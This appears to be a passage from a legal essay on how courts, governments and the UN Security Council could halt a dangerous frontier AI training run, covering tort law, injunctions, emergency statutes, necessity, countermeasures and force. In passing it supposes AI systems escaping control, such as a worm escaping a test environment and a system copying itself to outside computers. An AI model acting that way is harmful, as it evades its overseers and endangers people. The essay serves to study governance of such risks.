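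Even without such a decision, State B's custom differs from the fishing rule, which Gray traced through centuries of practice. The fishing rule prohibited specific conduct by naval officers, while the no-harm rule requires a state to be diligent and does not direct a company to do anything. In Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004), the Court also told judges to be cautious about letting private plaintiffs sue under custom. It required a rule as definite and widely accepted as the eighteenth-century ban on piracy, and no rule about AI training comes close to meeting that standard.

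Scholars disagree about how much of Gray's statement still holds. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argued in 1997 that custom is not federal law unless Congress or the Constitution makes it so. Harold Koh defended the older view that federal courts may apply custom directly. Even if Koh is right, a judge would need a further step to extend a duty of the United States to the developer.

Customary international law is also part of Dutch law, but the Dutch Supreme Court held in 1959 that judges may not use it to set aside a statute. That limit matters little if no statute permits the training run. A Dutch judge could use the no-harm rule to help decide how careful a company must be, although the duty of care would come from Dutch law.

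### Why an order needs a legal basis

The European Convention also protects the company's property, and a state may interfere with that right only under conditions "provided for by law". Interpreting a similar phrase in the Sunday Times case (1979), which concerned free expression, the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee, with advice if necessary, what their conduct may lead to. The court accepted English judge-made law, so the law does not have to be a statute.

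A minister's letter ordering the company to stop on the basis of Trail Smelter would probably fail this test. Even if the company knew of the case, it could not have known that a duty on governments gave a minister power over its computers. A general law of negligence would be easier to defend, especially against a company that knows its own estimate of the risk is 1%.

Dutch courts have required a statute even for measures meant to improve public health. In 1973 the Dutch Supreme Court stopped Amsterdam from adding fluoride to its drinking water to prevent tooth decay, because no statute clearly allowed it. The size of a benefit doesn't give an official a power that the law has withheld, even though stopping a training run could save far more people than fluoride would. Requiring a statute also protects people from governments that invent emergencies. Parliament can meet the requirement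 by passing a short act.

### Negligence and strict liability

General domestic law already places duties on companies, mostly through lawsuits for damages. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American negligence law requires developers to take reasonable care towards everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. In one of the paper's examples, researchers ask a new model, before its release, to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The developer may be liable for not taking enough care to contain the worm.

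A developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. They infer that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, can influence what a court considers reasonable.

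Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat ruling, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a pause for testing would cost the company $5 billion, and a court values a life at $10 million. At a 1% chance of 800 million deaths, the expected loss is $80 trillion. Even if the estimate is 10,000 times too high, the expected loss is $8 billion, so the company should still pause if the pause would remove the risk.

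The company looks careless under the formula, but State B can't win damages before anyone is hurt, because a plaintiff needs an injury caused by the company's conduct. Damages also deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If the company were worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything would be an expected cost of $10 billion, a tiny fraction of the expected loss to everyone else. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider such liability unfair.

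Liability can also weaken the evidence State B depends on. A company that fears a negligence suit may avoid investigating or recording its risks. Few lawyers would advise a client to write down a 1% risk estimate unless required to. A legislature could correct this by requiring risk assessments.

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Training frontier models is rare and might be very dangerous, so it could qualify, but courts seldom add new activities. They usually refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That exception would not help a developer whose system escaped during training, because the developer was running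 the system in its own data centre.

Strict liability still only makes a company pay for harm. It would not make the training run unlawful, and causation would remain difficult to prove. Europe has no simpler AI-specific rule, because the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Injunctions before the harm

An injunction can stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. The most suitable American claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. A government lawyer can usually bring this claim. A private plaintiff must normally show harm different in kind from everyone else's, which is hard when the threatened harm is a global catastrophe.

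Courts have occasionally stopped a nuisance before it injured anyone. In Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a toxic waste landfill and dig up what it had buried, even though the landfill had state permits. The court acted because the site lay over an abandoned coal mine and the evidence showed that a serious leak was highly probable. A 1% estimate would not meet that standard. In a concurring opinion, however, Justice Howard Ryan argued that courts should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach resembles the International Law Commission's test for cross-border risk and suits the training run much better, but the majority did not adopt it.

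In the Reserve Mining case (1975), a federal appeals court ordered an iron ore company to stop dumping waste into Lake Superior, although scientists could not quantify the danger. Fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota, but nobody could prove that illness was more likely than not. The court gave the company reasonable time to stop and let the plant stay open. It relied on a federal water pollution statute that covered discharges "endangering" health. The case shows that this one word in a statute can allow a court to act without proof that harm is probable, but State B has no similar statute on AI.

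A plaintiff in a federal court must also have standing. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), five justices of the US Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", although the Court has also accepted a "substantial risk". The Ninth Circuit applied the same basic requirement in the collider suit. Some courts have accepted small probabilities. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule that might give each of its members about a one-in-200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. The training run's risk of death would be about 200 times as high. But the group had nearly half a million members, so a few of them could be expected to fall ill, and the figures came from the government's own risk model. Judges on the same court later became more reluctant to base standing on increased risk.

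A quick order, called a preliminary injunction, is even harder to get. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking one must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, not merely possible. State B could argue that the harm is exposure to the risk, which is certain once the run begins. A court might answer that this would make the likelihood requirement meaningless.

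Plaintiffs in at least one suit have asked an American court to freeze AI development, partly on safety grounds. In P.M. v. OpenAI, filed in California in June 2023, they sought to halt commercial development of the company's products until it adopted safeguards. Most of their claims concerned personal data, and they withdrew the case within months. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. Copyright holders can establish standing much more easily because they can point to an injury that has already happened, but an injunction for them would restrict the data a developer uses without restricting how dangerous its model could be.

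### General statutes and emergency powers

The American government could also look for authority in statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, of which the Defense Production Act is the most flexible. Congress let the seizure power from the steel case lapse in 1953, but the act still allows the President to give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress renews these powers for limited periods. In 2023 President Biden used the act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

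Requiring a company to report on a training run is a much smaller demand than requiring it to stop. A president could try to end the run indirectly by allocating the company's chips to government work. The company would reply that the act exists to increase the supply of things the country needs, not to keep anyone from making a product. An allocation that left the chips idle would be especially hard to defend.

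Export controls apply when goods, software or technology leave the United States or reach foreign nationals. They can keep advanced chips from a foreign developer or restrict the transfer of model weights. A January 2025 rule would have restricted such transfers, but the government dropped it that May. Export controls do not give officials general power over an American company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there.

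The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has stronger language, allowing the President to "prevent or prohibit" many kinds of transactions during a declared emergency. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority found no mention of tariffs or duties in the act's list of powers, and would not read the power to "regulate" imports as a power to tax them.

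A ban on a transaction is closer to the act's wording than a tariff is. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissenters' observation that nobody disputed the President's power to impose a total embargo on a country's imports. But the act has two conditions that the run might not meet. The threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and the order must concern property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If an American company trains its own model in Texas, the threat is domestic. A foreign investor's stake might satisfy the property condition, but the threat would still come from inside the United States.

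Roberts also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress before claiming a power of great economic and political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Only two colleagues joined him in applying the doctrine, because the other three in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The dissenters wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine. It is therefore uncertain how the justices would divide over an AI order that a president justified by national security. But at least three justices would probably demand clearer authorisation if a president relied on vague statutory wording to stop a whole industry's training runs.

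### If State A is the United States

An American judge would be unlikely to use the no-harm rule to order the run stopped, and a president would struggle to find a statute that clearly allows stopping it. Congress could pass one, because the Court accepted in the steel judgment that Congress may regulate private business and take property for public use. The United States therefore has the power to restrict the run, even though its President may not exercise that power alone.

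Until Congress acted, the attorney general of the state with the data centre would be the most promising plaintiff. She would not have to show a special injury, and she could bring a public nuisance claim in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. The frontier AI acts in California, New York and Illinois leave such claims available. She should ask for a pause until independent assessors have checked the company's estimate. A pause would interfere less with the company than a permanent ban and would give the judge something specific to supervise.

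She would probably lose under the majority's test in Wilsonville, unless independent experts considered the danger much greater than 1%. Under Justice Ryan's approach, she would have a serious case. A federal statute could displace her claim. A president who favoured the run could not defeat it with a memorandum alone, because the Court held in Medellín that the President could not displace Texas law that way.

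An injunction pausing a training run would protect everyone, even if only one person had sued. In Trump v. CASA (2025), the US Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people who are not parties to a case, but it accepted that some orders inevitably benefit others, such as an order that a neighbour turn down loud music. An order to pause a training run would be similar, because a company cannot pause the run for only one resident.

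### If State A is the Netherlands

A Dutch foundation could follow Urgenda and sue the state under the right to life. The state's duty to act on uncertain dangers would help the foundation. But Urgenda would be difficult to apply to AI training, because the Dutch government had accepted the science on climate change and the judges called the situation exceptional. The judges could also take a specific target from international agreement, whereas governments have not agreed on an acceptable probability of catastrophe for a training run.

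The foundation should therefore ask the court to set a goal that doesn't require such a number. It could seek an order that the government ensure an independent assessment before the run starts. This would leave the government free to choose how to do so, as Dutch law requires. If the government needed new legislation to compel the company, parliament would have to pass it quickly.

The foundation could also sue the company directly. The University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands* lists a second basis for Urgenda's claim, the general duty of care in Section 162 of Book 6 of the Dutch Civil Code. This duty applies to companies as well as the state. It includes unwritten standards of proper conduct, so the foundation would not need an AI statute. A Dutch court can order a defendant to perform a legal duty, and in urgent cases a judge can give an interim order within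 weeks.

Dutch courts judge the creation of danger much as Hand did. In a 1965 case, a customer in an Amsterdam café fell through a cellar hatch that a Coca-Cola deliveryman had left open. The Dutch Supreme Court asked how likely people were to be inattentive and have an accident, how serious the accident could be, and how much trouble it would have been to prevent. The foundation would argue that a pause is a small burden compared with a 1% chance of 800 million deaths. The company would reply that anyone can see how a person falls through a hatch, while its assessors may be wrong about how a catastrophe would come about.

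The closest precedent for such an order is the Shell litigation. In 2021 a court in The Hague relied on the duty of care to order Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court set the order aside in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, defined partly by human rights, but it could not derive a specific percentage for one company from the scientific evidence. It also doubted that reducing Shell's fuel sales would help if other companies sold the fuel instead. An AI developer would make the same argument about rivals who might train a similar model. Both objections are weaker against a request for a pause and an assessment, because the court would not have to choose a percentage and because this run creates its own danger.

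A Dutch mayor might be able to act fastest. Under Article 175 of the Municipalities Act, a mayor may issue the orders she considers necessary to limit the danger when there is serious fear of a disaster. Parliament wrote this for events such as floods and riots, and a court would probably want evidence of a more immediate threat than a disputed risk estimate could show. When the Netherlands used local emergency rules against Covid-19 in 2020, critics objected that such rules could not restrict constitutional rights for months, and parliament replaced them with a temporary act that December. A mayor could more plausibly order a pause of a few days after an AI agent had escaped from the training run, while the government prepared a law for anything longer.

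## What other states and the Security Council may do

If State A's government and courts let the training run go ahead, State B can protest, withhold its cooperation or turn to the UN Security Council. State B needs a legal excuse if it wants to pressure State A by breaking a promise to it. The two excuses that might apply are the plea of necessity and countermeasures, both of which the International Court of Justice examined in a dispute about dams on the Danube.

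### Hungary's plea of ecological necessity

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks, with a power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and another dam at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. It feared the reservoir upstream would spoil the groundwater and erosion below the dam would reduce the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity".

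The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an international duty when that was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. In its 1997 judgment the International Court of Justice took the conditions from a 1980 draft by the International Law Commission and held that they reflect customary law:

- an essential interest of the state was at stake;
- a grave and imminent peril threatened that interest;
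- breaking the obligation was the only means of protecting it;
- the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation was owed;
- the state pleading necessity had not contributed to the situation.

A state must meet all of these conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has done so.

The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but not that a grave and imminent peril existed in 1989. It acknowledged that a peril is a risk and not yet damage, but held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. The dangers from the reservoir were uncertain, partly because the two countries had not yet settled how to operate the power station. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring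 after construction. The Court took this as a sign that nobody had established a peril, and it did not have to decide which country had the better science.

The Court said that a long-term peril might count as imminent once it is established that the distance in time does not make it any "less certain and inevitable".

Hungary could also have responded in other ways, by discharging gravel into the river to offset the erosion and by treating river water for Budapest, although both would have cost more. The Court added that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work in 1983, asked to speed it up in 1989, and suspended it three months later. By fourteen votes to one, the Court held that Hungary had not been entitled to stop the work. Even if its plea had succeeded, the treaty would have stayed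 in force, and Hungary accepted that it would still have had to compensate its partner.

### Whether State B could plead necessity

State B needs the plea of necessity only if its action would otherwise be unlawful. This would be the case if, for example, a trade agreement obliged it to keep supplying cooling equipment for State A's data centres and it stopped deliveries to delay the training run. If State A sued, State B would have to meet the same conditions as Hungary.

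State B would easily establish an essential interest, since a tenth of its population might die. The 1980 draft referred to an essential interest "of the State", but the final wording in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) omits those words. State B could therefore rely on the survival of people everywhere, as well as that of its own population.

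The peril condition is the hardest to meet, because a 1% chance of catastrophe is neither certain nor inevitable. State B could argue that the peril is the risk itself, which everyone will certainly face once the run starts. The Court's remark that a peril is a kind of risk gives this some support. But that reading would turn every possible harm into a certain peril, and the Court would have had to accept Hungary's fears. The International Law Commission's commentary is slightly less strict, allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

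The plea of necessity requires a peril that is both grave and imminent, so an enormous potential harm cannot make up for a low probability, as it can under the Commission's test for prevention. The stricter requirement is justified because necessity would release State B from a promise, while the duty of prevention only requires State A to take care. Treaties would offer little security if any state could release itself by pointing to a 1% risk.

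State B's best legal claim also weakens this plea. State B asks for an assessment because nobody knows exactly how dangerous the run is, and State A could use that request against it, much as the Court used the Hungarian scientists' report. State B should therefore say in its diplomatic notes that existing evidence already shows a serious danger, and that the assessment is needed to find out whether safeguards can reduce it. The peril would be much easier to establish if the company discovered during the run that the system had copied itself to outside computers.

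State B must also show that it had no other means of protecting the interest at stake. The Commission's commentary excludes the plea when a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one, and counts cooperation through international organisations as an alternative. If the training run will take four months and the International Court of Justice has jurisdiction, State B could hardly justify not requesting an interim order. The breach must also actually protect the interest. Withholding cooling equipment would fail this test if the company could buy it elsewhere within a week.

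The Court never decided whether Hungary had seriously impaired Czechoslovakia's essential interests. Delaying a commercial project by a few months would probably not seriously impair State A's essential interests, although State A might say that its national defence depends on the model. Cutting the power supply to an entire region, including its hospitals, would be much harder to excuse. The final articles also protect the essential interests of "the international community as a whole". State A could invoke the model's medical benefits, but few of them would be lost in a delay of a few months.

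State B did not create the danger, so it should meet the last condition. It might fail that condition if its state pension fund had financed the company after reading the 1% estimate.

The plea of necessity could also help State A if it stopped the run and a foreign shareholder sued under an investment treaty. Argentina relied on necessity when investors challenged the emergency measures it took in its 2001–02 financial crisis, and arbitrators reached opposite results on much the same facts. In 2005 the tribunal in CMS v. Argentina rejected the plea, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis. In 2006 the tribunal in LG&E v. Argentina accepted it for a period of about 17 months. A government that ignored warnings about AI for years before acting would risk the objection in CMS, that it had contributed to the danger itself.

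### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that a state takes to induce another state to comply with international law. State B would have to prove that State A had already broken a duty, but not that a peril was imminent.

Czechoslovakia's response to Hungary shows how a state can go too far. It built its own dam upstream and in October 1992 diverted the Danube, taking between 80 and 90% of the river's water for its own use. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that this was at least a lawful countermeasure. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary had acted wrongfully and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. But the Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the shared river.

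The Court did not object to the eleven months of construction before the diversion, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works and preparing for a wrongful act is not the same as committing one. State B may therefore prepare its response before the run begins. State A could likewise argue that the training run is only preparation for a later release. That argument would fail if State B's complaint is that State A did not assess the run in time, because State A commits that breach before any release.

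The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles. State B must first call on State A to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. As far as possible, it must choose measures that allow both states to resume their obligations afterwards, and it must end the measures once State A complies.

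State B would act at its own risk, because if a court later found that the no-harm rule does not cover AI training, State A would not have breached that rule and State B's response would be unlawful. State B would have a stronger legal case if State A had broken a binding public promise like the one France made about nuclear tests.

The response must also be proportionate to the injury and to the rights involved. In a 1978 air traffic dispute, France had stopped Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris. The arbitrators accepted that the United States could respond by barring some French flights to Los Angeles, since this did not seem clearly disproportionate to France's action. State B could similarly suspend an agreement on technology or research. If State B had 20 million people, the company's estimate would imply an expected loss of 20,000 lives there, which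 would support more than a token response. But freezing all of State A's assets because State A had not yet completed an assessment would be difficult to defend.

State B would be wiser to confine itself to economic measures than to hack the data centre, even if hacking seems more direct. The main danger is that a hack could count as a use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, observes that a growing number of states accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force without physical damage, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. He thinks that impairing computer systems or deleting data can cross this threshold. A hack might also be irreversible if it deleted the model's saved weights, though one that only paused the run for a week might be reversible.

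### Countermeasures by other states

The law is less clear on whether a state that is not specially injured may take countermeasures. Any state may demand an end to the breach of an obligation owed to all, but making that demand does not require the state to breach its own duties, as a countermeasure would. In 2001 the Commission thought there was too little state practice to settle the question, so its articles leave open the right of such states to take "lawful measures".

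Some governments have acted as if they had this right. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav airline flights over the repression in Kosovo, without giving the year's notice that an aviation agreement required. It justified this on "moral and political grounds", which is poor evidence of *opinio juris*. Since 2022, Western governments have frozen roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, although Russia had attacked Ukraine, not them. The international lawyer Martin Dawidowicz argued in a 2017 book that practice already supports countermeasures by states not directly injured. But the best examples concern aggression or atrocities, and a failure to assess a training run is much less serious unless one counts the harm that might follow.

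This uncertainty may matter less for a global danger. If the catastrophe would reach every country, each could claim that State A owed it an individual duty of prevention. State B would gain many potential allies, but many countermeasures that are each moderate could together be excessive, so the states involved would have to coordinate them.

### Refusing to trade

State B needs no legal justification for unfriendly but lawful measures, known as retorsion. For example, it may recall its ambassador, end scientific cooperation that no treaty requires, or refuse visas to the company's engineers.

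Customary law does not generally oblige one state to trade with another. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that the United States did not violate the customary ban on intervention when it ended aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. But the court found that the embargo breached a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. State B may likewise refuse to sell chips for the run unless it has agreed to permit such sales.

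Most governments belong to the World Trade Organization, whose main agreement on goods generally prohibits bans on exports to other members. The agreement has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, which suits State B well if it applies its policy evenly. A ban aimed only at State A would look arbitrary if State B kept selling chips for equally dangerous training runs elsewhere. State B could instead sell to any buyer that accepts an independent assessment of large training runs.

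The agreement also has an exception for essential security interests, but a government cannot always decide for itself whether it applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether an "emergency in international relations" existed. A serious disagreement about a risk estimate might not qualify as one. The losing side can often block a WTO ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019.

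Export controls on AI hardware are already common. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 the Netherlands expanded its licensing rules for the machines that make them. China challenged the American controls at the WTO. The American and Dutch governments cited national security, not a duty to prevent catastrophe, so their controls do little to establish a customary rule about training. The controls do show that a few supplier countries can affect who can train a large model.

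State B has no AI industry, so it probably has no chips to withhold. It would have to persuade the countries that make them to refuse sales to the company before it has installed all its chips. After that, a refusal would do little to stop a training run, although it could make replacements harder to find.

### Force against a data centre

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state, and bombing a data centre would be a use of force. The Charter allows force only if the Security Council authorises it or a state defends itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a company training a model is not attacking anyone. The International Court of Justice has also held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks.

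Lawyers disagree about how long a threatened state must wait before using force. The traditional formula comes from the Caroline incident of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers still accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, while others believe that Article 51 requires an attack to have begun.

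Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British foreign ministry, proposed a broader test in 2012 for attacks by armed groups. He would consider how likely and how severe the attack is, and whether the state will have another chance to prevent it. Severity and the lack of another chance would help State B, because a training run may be the last point when anyone can stop a dangerous system. But the test still requires someone to be preparing an attack, so it would not cover an accident in a data centre. State B's argument would be stronger if State A planned to use the finished model to disable State B's defences.

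State practice also counts against striking a facility because of what it might later produce. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq and said it was preventing Iraq from building atomic bombs for use against Israel. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, many international lawyers considered the strikes unlawful because no Iranian attack was imminent. In both cases the attackers at least alleged that the target state had a hostile purpose, which State B does not.

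Legal writing on AI and self-defence has mostly dealt with governments that use AI. Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray (2019) considered how states might use machine learning to predict an attack and decide whether to respond. Buchan asks whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when its AI system causes destruction the state did not intend. In one example, faulty facial recognition leads a drone to kill the wrong person in another country. If a breach does not require intent, a government might commit one by accident through its own AI system, but that would not make a private company's training run an attack by State A.

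*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrence system in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. The paper predicts and proposes this system but does not identify a right under the UN Charter to carry out such strikes. A strike could also start a war without destroying copies of the model held elsewhere.

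The plea of necessity does not fill this gap, because the articles on state responsibility exclude it for breaches of peremptory norms, which include the ban on aggression. State B's closest precedent is from 1967, when the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The Commission treats this as an example of necessity. But the oil was already spilling, and Britain did not bomb another state's territory, whereas a data centre stands on State A's soil and has people working in it.

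### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council could authorise measures that State B may not take alone. If it determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a situation is a threat to the peace, it can order economic measures or authorise force. UN members must carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over other treaties, including trade agreements. The Council does not have to find that State A has broken the law, so it could act even if the no-harm rule does not cover software.

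The Security Council can treat a non-military danger as a threat to the peace. In September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, the Council declared the scale of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. It can also order a state to suspend work on a technology. In July 2006 it required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development, even though Iran claimed a right to peaceful enrichment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That order is a useful precedent for suspending a training run before it produces anything dangerous. But the Council had years of reports on Iran from international inspectors, and Iran kept enriching uranium despite the sanctions that followed.

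### Resolution 1540 and law without a treaty

The Iranian order applied to one country, but in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, the Council imposed permanent duties on every state. It acted shortly after the world learned that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. The existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction mainly regulated governments, not private suppliers or terrorists.

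The Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. It then required all states to do three things:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain such weapons;
- enact and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them;
- control related materials, including through physical security, border checks and export rules.

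States had to report their progress to a Council committee, and more than 180 have done so. The committee cannot punish a state for failing to comply. Its mandate runs until 2032.

Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislator. States normally choose which treaties to join, and many parliaments vote on them first, but here the Council's fifteen members had created duties for nearly 200 states. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution but argued that the Council should not legislate for the world. India warned that using the Council's enforcement powers in this way could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Supporters replied that negotiating a treaty would take too long. The international lawyer Stefan Talmon concluded in 2005 that the Charter permits the Council to legislate, within limits such as proportionality.

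Talmon has the better legal argument, because Article 39 gives the Council wide discretion and does not restrict it to crises in particular countries. The legitimacy objection is still serious, especially for AI. Resolution 1540 supplemented treaties that had already outlawed or limited the weapons concerned, whereas a resolution on AI training would have to create the basic rule as well as the means of enforcing it.

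### Applying the model to AI

Resolution 1540 might already apply to an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. It defines "related materials" to include technology that appears on national control lists and could be used to design such weapons. If State A put the model's weights on its list, it would have to secure them, which would address theft more than the danger of the training run itself. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution fails to account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. She is writing about AI-enabled weapons, and a general-purpose model in training fits the resolution even less well.

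Copying the text of Resolution 1540 would not be enough, because it defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company with a state permit might fall outside that definition, so a resolution aimed at training runs would have to cover authorised developers too. It could require every state to license runs above a certain size, have independent experts assess them, and refuse permission if the remaining risk was too high.

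Jon Truby, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), has proposed a UN-backed framework for dealing with an AI system that has escaped. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from NUS's Centre for International Law, summarises the framework, which includes warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. Truby also wants a single authorised channel for containing the system and communicating with it. He relies on due diligence, the prevention of cross-border harm and the protection of life, much as State B does. But his plan would not stop the training run that produced the system unless the warning signs included dangerous results during training.

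A treaty would have a firmer basis because the states it binds would have consented to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, verify the limits by tracking AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The agreement would bind these two main host states only if both joined. The Security Council can bind a state that refuses to join a treaty, but any permanent member can veto the resolution.

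### The veto

A Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each block it by voting against. If State A were the United States or China, it could veto any order to suspend the run. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement measures.

The veto can also block a general resolution that orders no country to do anything specific. In December 2021, twelve members supported a draft that would have treated climate change as a security issue across the Council's work. Russia vetoed it, partly because it thought the subject belonged in other UN bodies. A permanent member could easily raise a similar objection to a resolution on AI, since the General Assembly has already created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

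The Council has discussed AI without using these powers. UN News (2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that "the window is closing to shape AI". He cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as earlier successes, which states achieved largely through treaties. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says a later statement by four countries made it easier to raise AI issues in the Council but made no claim about governance. Company executives briefed the Council in September 2026, but this did not lead to a binding decision either.

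The permanent members might agree more easily on a resolution that did not restrict them. Resolution 1540 did not limit their nuclear arsenals, and an AI version could target terrorists and unlicensed developers while leaving each government free to license its own companies. That would close a gap if State A were a small country with no AI law, but it would do little about the largest training runs, which mostly take place in the United States and China.

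If a veto blocked the Council, State B could turn to the General Assembly. Since 2022 the Assembly has met automatically to debate each veto. Under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, it can also recommend collective measures when a veto prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace. A recommendation could neither oblige State A to stop the run nor release other states from their trade agreements, but the Assembly could ask chip-producing countries to withhold supplies wherever their existing obligations allow.
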